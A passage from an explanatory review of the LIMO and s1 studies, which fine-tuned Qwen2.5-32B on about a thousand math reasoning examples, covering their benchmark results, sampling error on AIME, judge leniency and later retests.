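Two studies from early 2025 applied the small-data idea to mathematics, where most answers are either right or wrong. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. Both fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on hard problems with long worked solutions, in which the solver checks and corrects its own steps. They compared the results with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had used large-scale reinforcement learning. This training differs from RLHF because, for mathematics, it mainly rewards correct answers.

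Muennighoff and colleagues offer an explanation close to Zhou and colleagues'. They suggest that the ability to reason is already present after pretraining and that the thousand examples only activate it. Ye and colleagues make the same argument but add that pretraining must have covered the subject well. When they trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0% on the hardest exam, compared with 57.1% for LIMO.

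That exam was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems with whole-number answers. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA tests PhD-level science. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct appears twice below because the two groups got different scores for it.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in *LIMO* | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
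| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in *s1* | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | not disclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | well over 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Scoring by answer key avoids the main problems with win rates. A correct answer earns the same credit however long or elegant the solution is, and there are no ties to count. LIMO and s1 both did better than o1-preview in mathematics but worse in science, and DeepSeek-R1 beat both on all three tests.

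Ye and colleagues used a program to check numerical answers in *LIMO*, but had a language model grade more complicated ones, such as equations. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten models on judging whether 600 answers were correct. Design changes rarely affected the judges' accuracy, but more detailed instructions made them less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. AIME's answers are whole numbers, which don't need a judge, so a judge's leniency doesn't affect its results.

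The starting model is a bigger complication. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model fresh from pretraining, but Alibaba had already put Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct through large-scale SFT and reinforcement learning, so the 817 or 1,000 examples added to that training rather than replacing it. The worked solutions also came largely from models trained by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 for LIMO and Google's Gemini for s1. Zhao and colleagues' rewritten answers raised a similar question about how much of a small dataset's benefit comes from the teacher model.

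Both teams chose their examples from far more than a thousand problems. Muennighoff and colleagues started from 59,029 and kept hard ones from many subjects. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions and rejected those that strong reasoning models solved too often. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the training solutions in *s1*, so correctness mattered less than one might expect. That suggests the model was learning a way of working more than facts.

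### Thirty questions

An exam with 30 questions gives a very rough measurement. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091,

or about 9 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 18 points. The abstract of *s1* puts its lead over o1-preview at up to 27%, but this is a relative figure. The actual difference on AIME is 12.1 points, or fewer than four questions. On MATH500, s1's lead of 7.5 points is clearly significant, with a margin of about 4, and so is its 13.7-point deficit on GPQA.

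Part of s1's AIME score comes from a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues and perhaps finds a mistake. This raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two questions. Muennighoff and colleagues tried several amounts of extra reasoning on the same exam and reported the best result, so the reported score is probably slightly too high.

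The model trained on the full pool of 59,000 examples scored 3.3 points higher on AIME than the one trained on 1,000, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to +20.0, so the AIME result doesn't show whether the extra data helped. On MATH500 the interval was much narrower, −2.6 to +2.2 points, which is good evidence that the other 58,000 examples added little in that setting.

Ye and colleagues reduced the randomness by generating 16 answers to every AIME problem. With the proportions in Miller's example, this would lower the standard error from 9.1 points to about 5.6. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tested models on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025 and found that scores also varied widely by year, with most models doing substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams.

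Test settings can change a score by as much as sampling error does. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5% in one study and 26.7% in the other on the same AIME exam. Ye and colleagues write that they ran every model under the same protocol, but their o1-preview scores match, to the decimal, those that Muennighoff and colleagues took from OpenAI's report. If Ye and colleagues also copied them, the settings may have differed between models.

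*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that differences between models on several judged benchmarks must exceed 0.41 to 1.24 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, to be distinguishable from noise. The median reported improvement was 0.28 points, and all 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's threshold.

### Repeating the exams

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many reasoning models with the same software and ten runs on each small exam. A model's AIME score could vary by up to 15 points between runs and by up to 8 when the hardware changed. Their results include s1.1, a newer version of s1 trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions instead of Gemini's. The models below all derive from Qwen2.5-7B.

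| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 38.7 |
| s1.1 | SFT, 1,000 examples | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 | 48.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | SFT, 17,000 examples | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| OpenThinker | SFT, 114,000 examples | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 | 55.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | reinforcement learning | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 | 47.6 |

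The thousand examples improved the model on every exam here. The gain was largest on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so leaked questions in the pretraining data can't explain that gain.

But larger datasets worked better still. OpenThinker beat s1.1 on all four exams, by 11.5 points on AIME 2024. This conflicts with *LIMO*, where the 817 examples beat OpenThoughts, the 114,000-example dataset behind OpenThinker, on every test. Ye and colleagues' 32B model trained on OpenThoughts scored only 80.6% on MATH500, while the 7B OpenThinker scored 88.3% in the retest. A model more than four times as large should have done better with the same data, so something probably went wrong when they trained or scored it. It is also possible that a 32B model needs fewer examples than a 7B one. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested only models of up to 7B, so we can't tell from their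 results.

The closest comparison with reinforcement learning is Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, used no SFT, and scored roughly the same as s1.1. SimpleRL-Zoo, which also used reinforcement learning on that pretrained model, did worse than s1.1, with 14.0% on AIME 2024 and 4.3% on AIME 2025. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples can therefore match at least some reinforcement learning on benchmarks scored by answer key. The comparison isn't even, though, because s1.1 started from a version of the model that Alibaba had already tuned, and it was trained on solutions from a much stronger reasoning model.

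Newer work suggests that the best amount of data depends on how good the model already is. *CHIMERA* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, already a strong model, on a small set of machine-written reasoning examples and raised its AIME 2024 score by 5.3 points and its GPQA score by 4.3. Three existing datasets made the same model worse, including the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples that had helped the older 7B model so much. But careful selection may matter less with stronger models. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO's examples with a lower-quality set and found that LIMO's advantage shrank as the models became more capable.

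Scoring by answer key also misses some differences between reasoning models. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on LIMO's data and on sets about ten times as large, then tested how well they recovered when their reasoning had been led off course. Among checkpoints with similar benchmark scores, those trained on the larger sets recovered about equally well, while those trained on LIMO's data varied widely.
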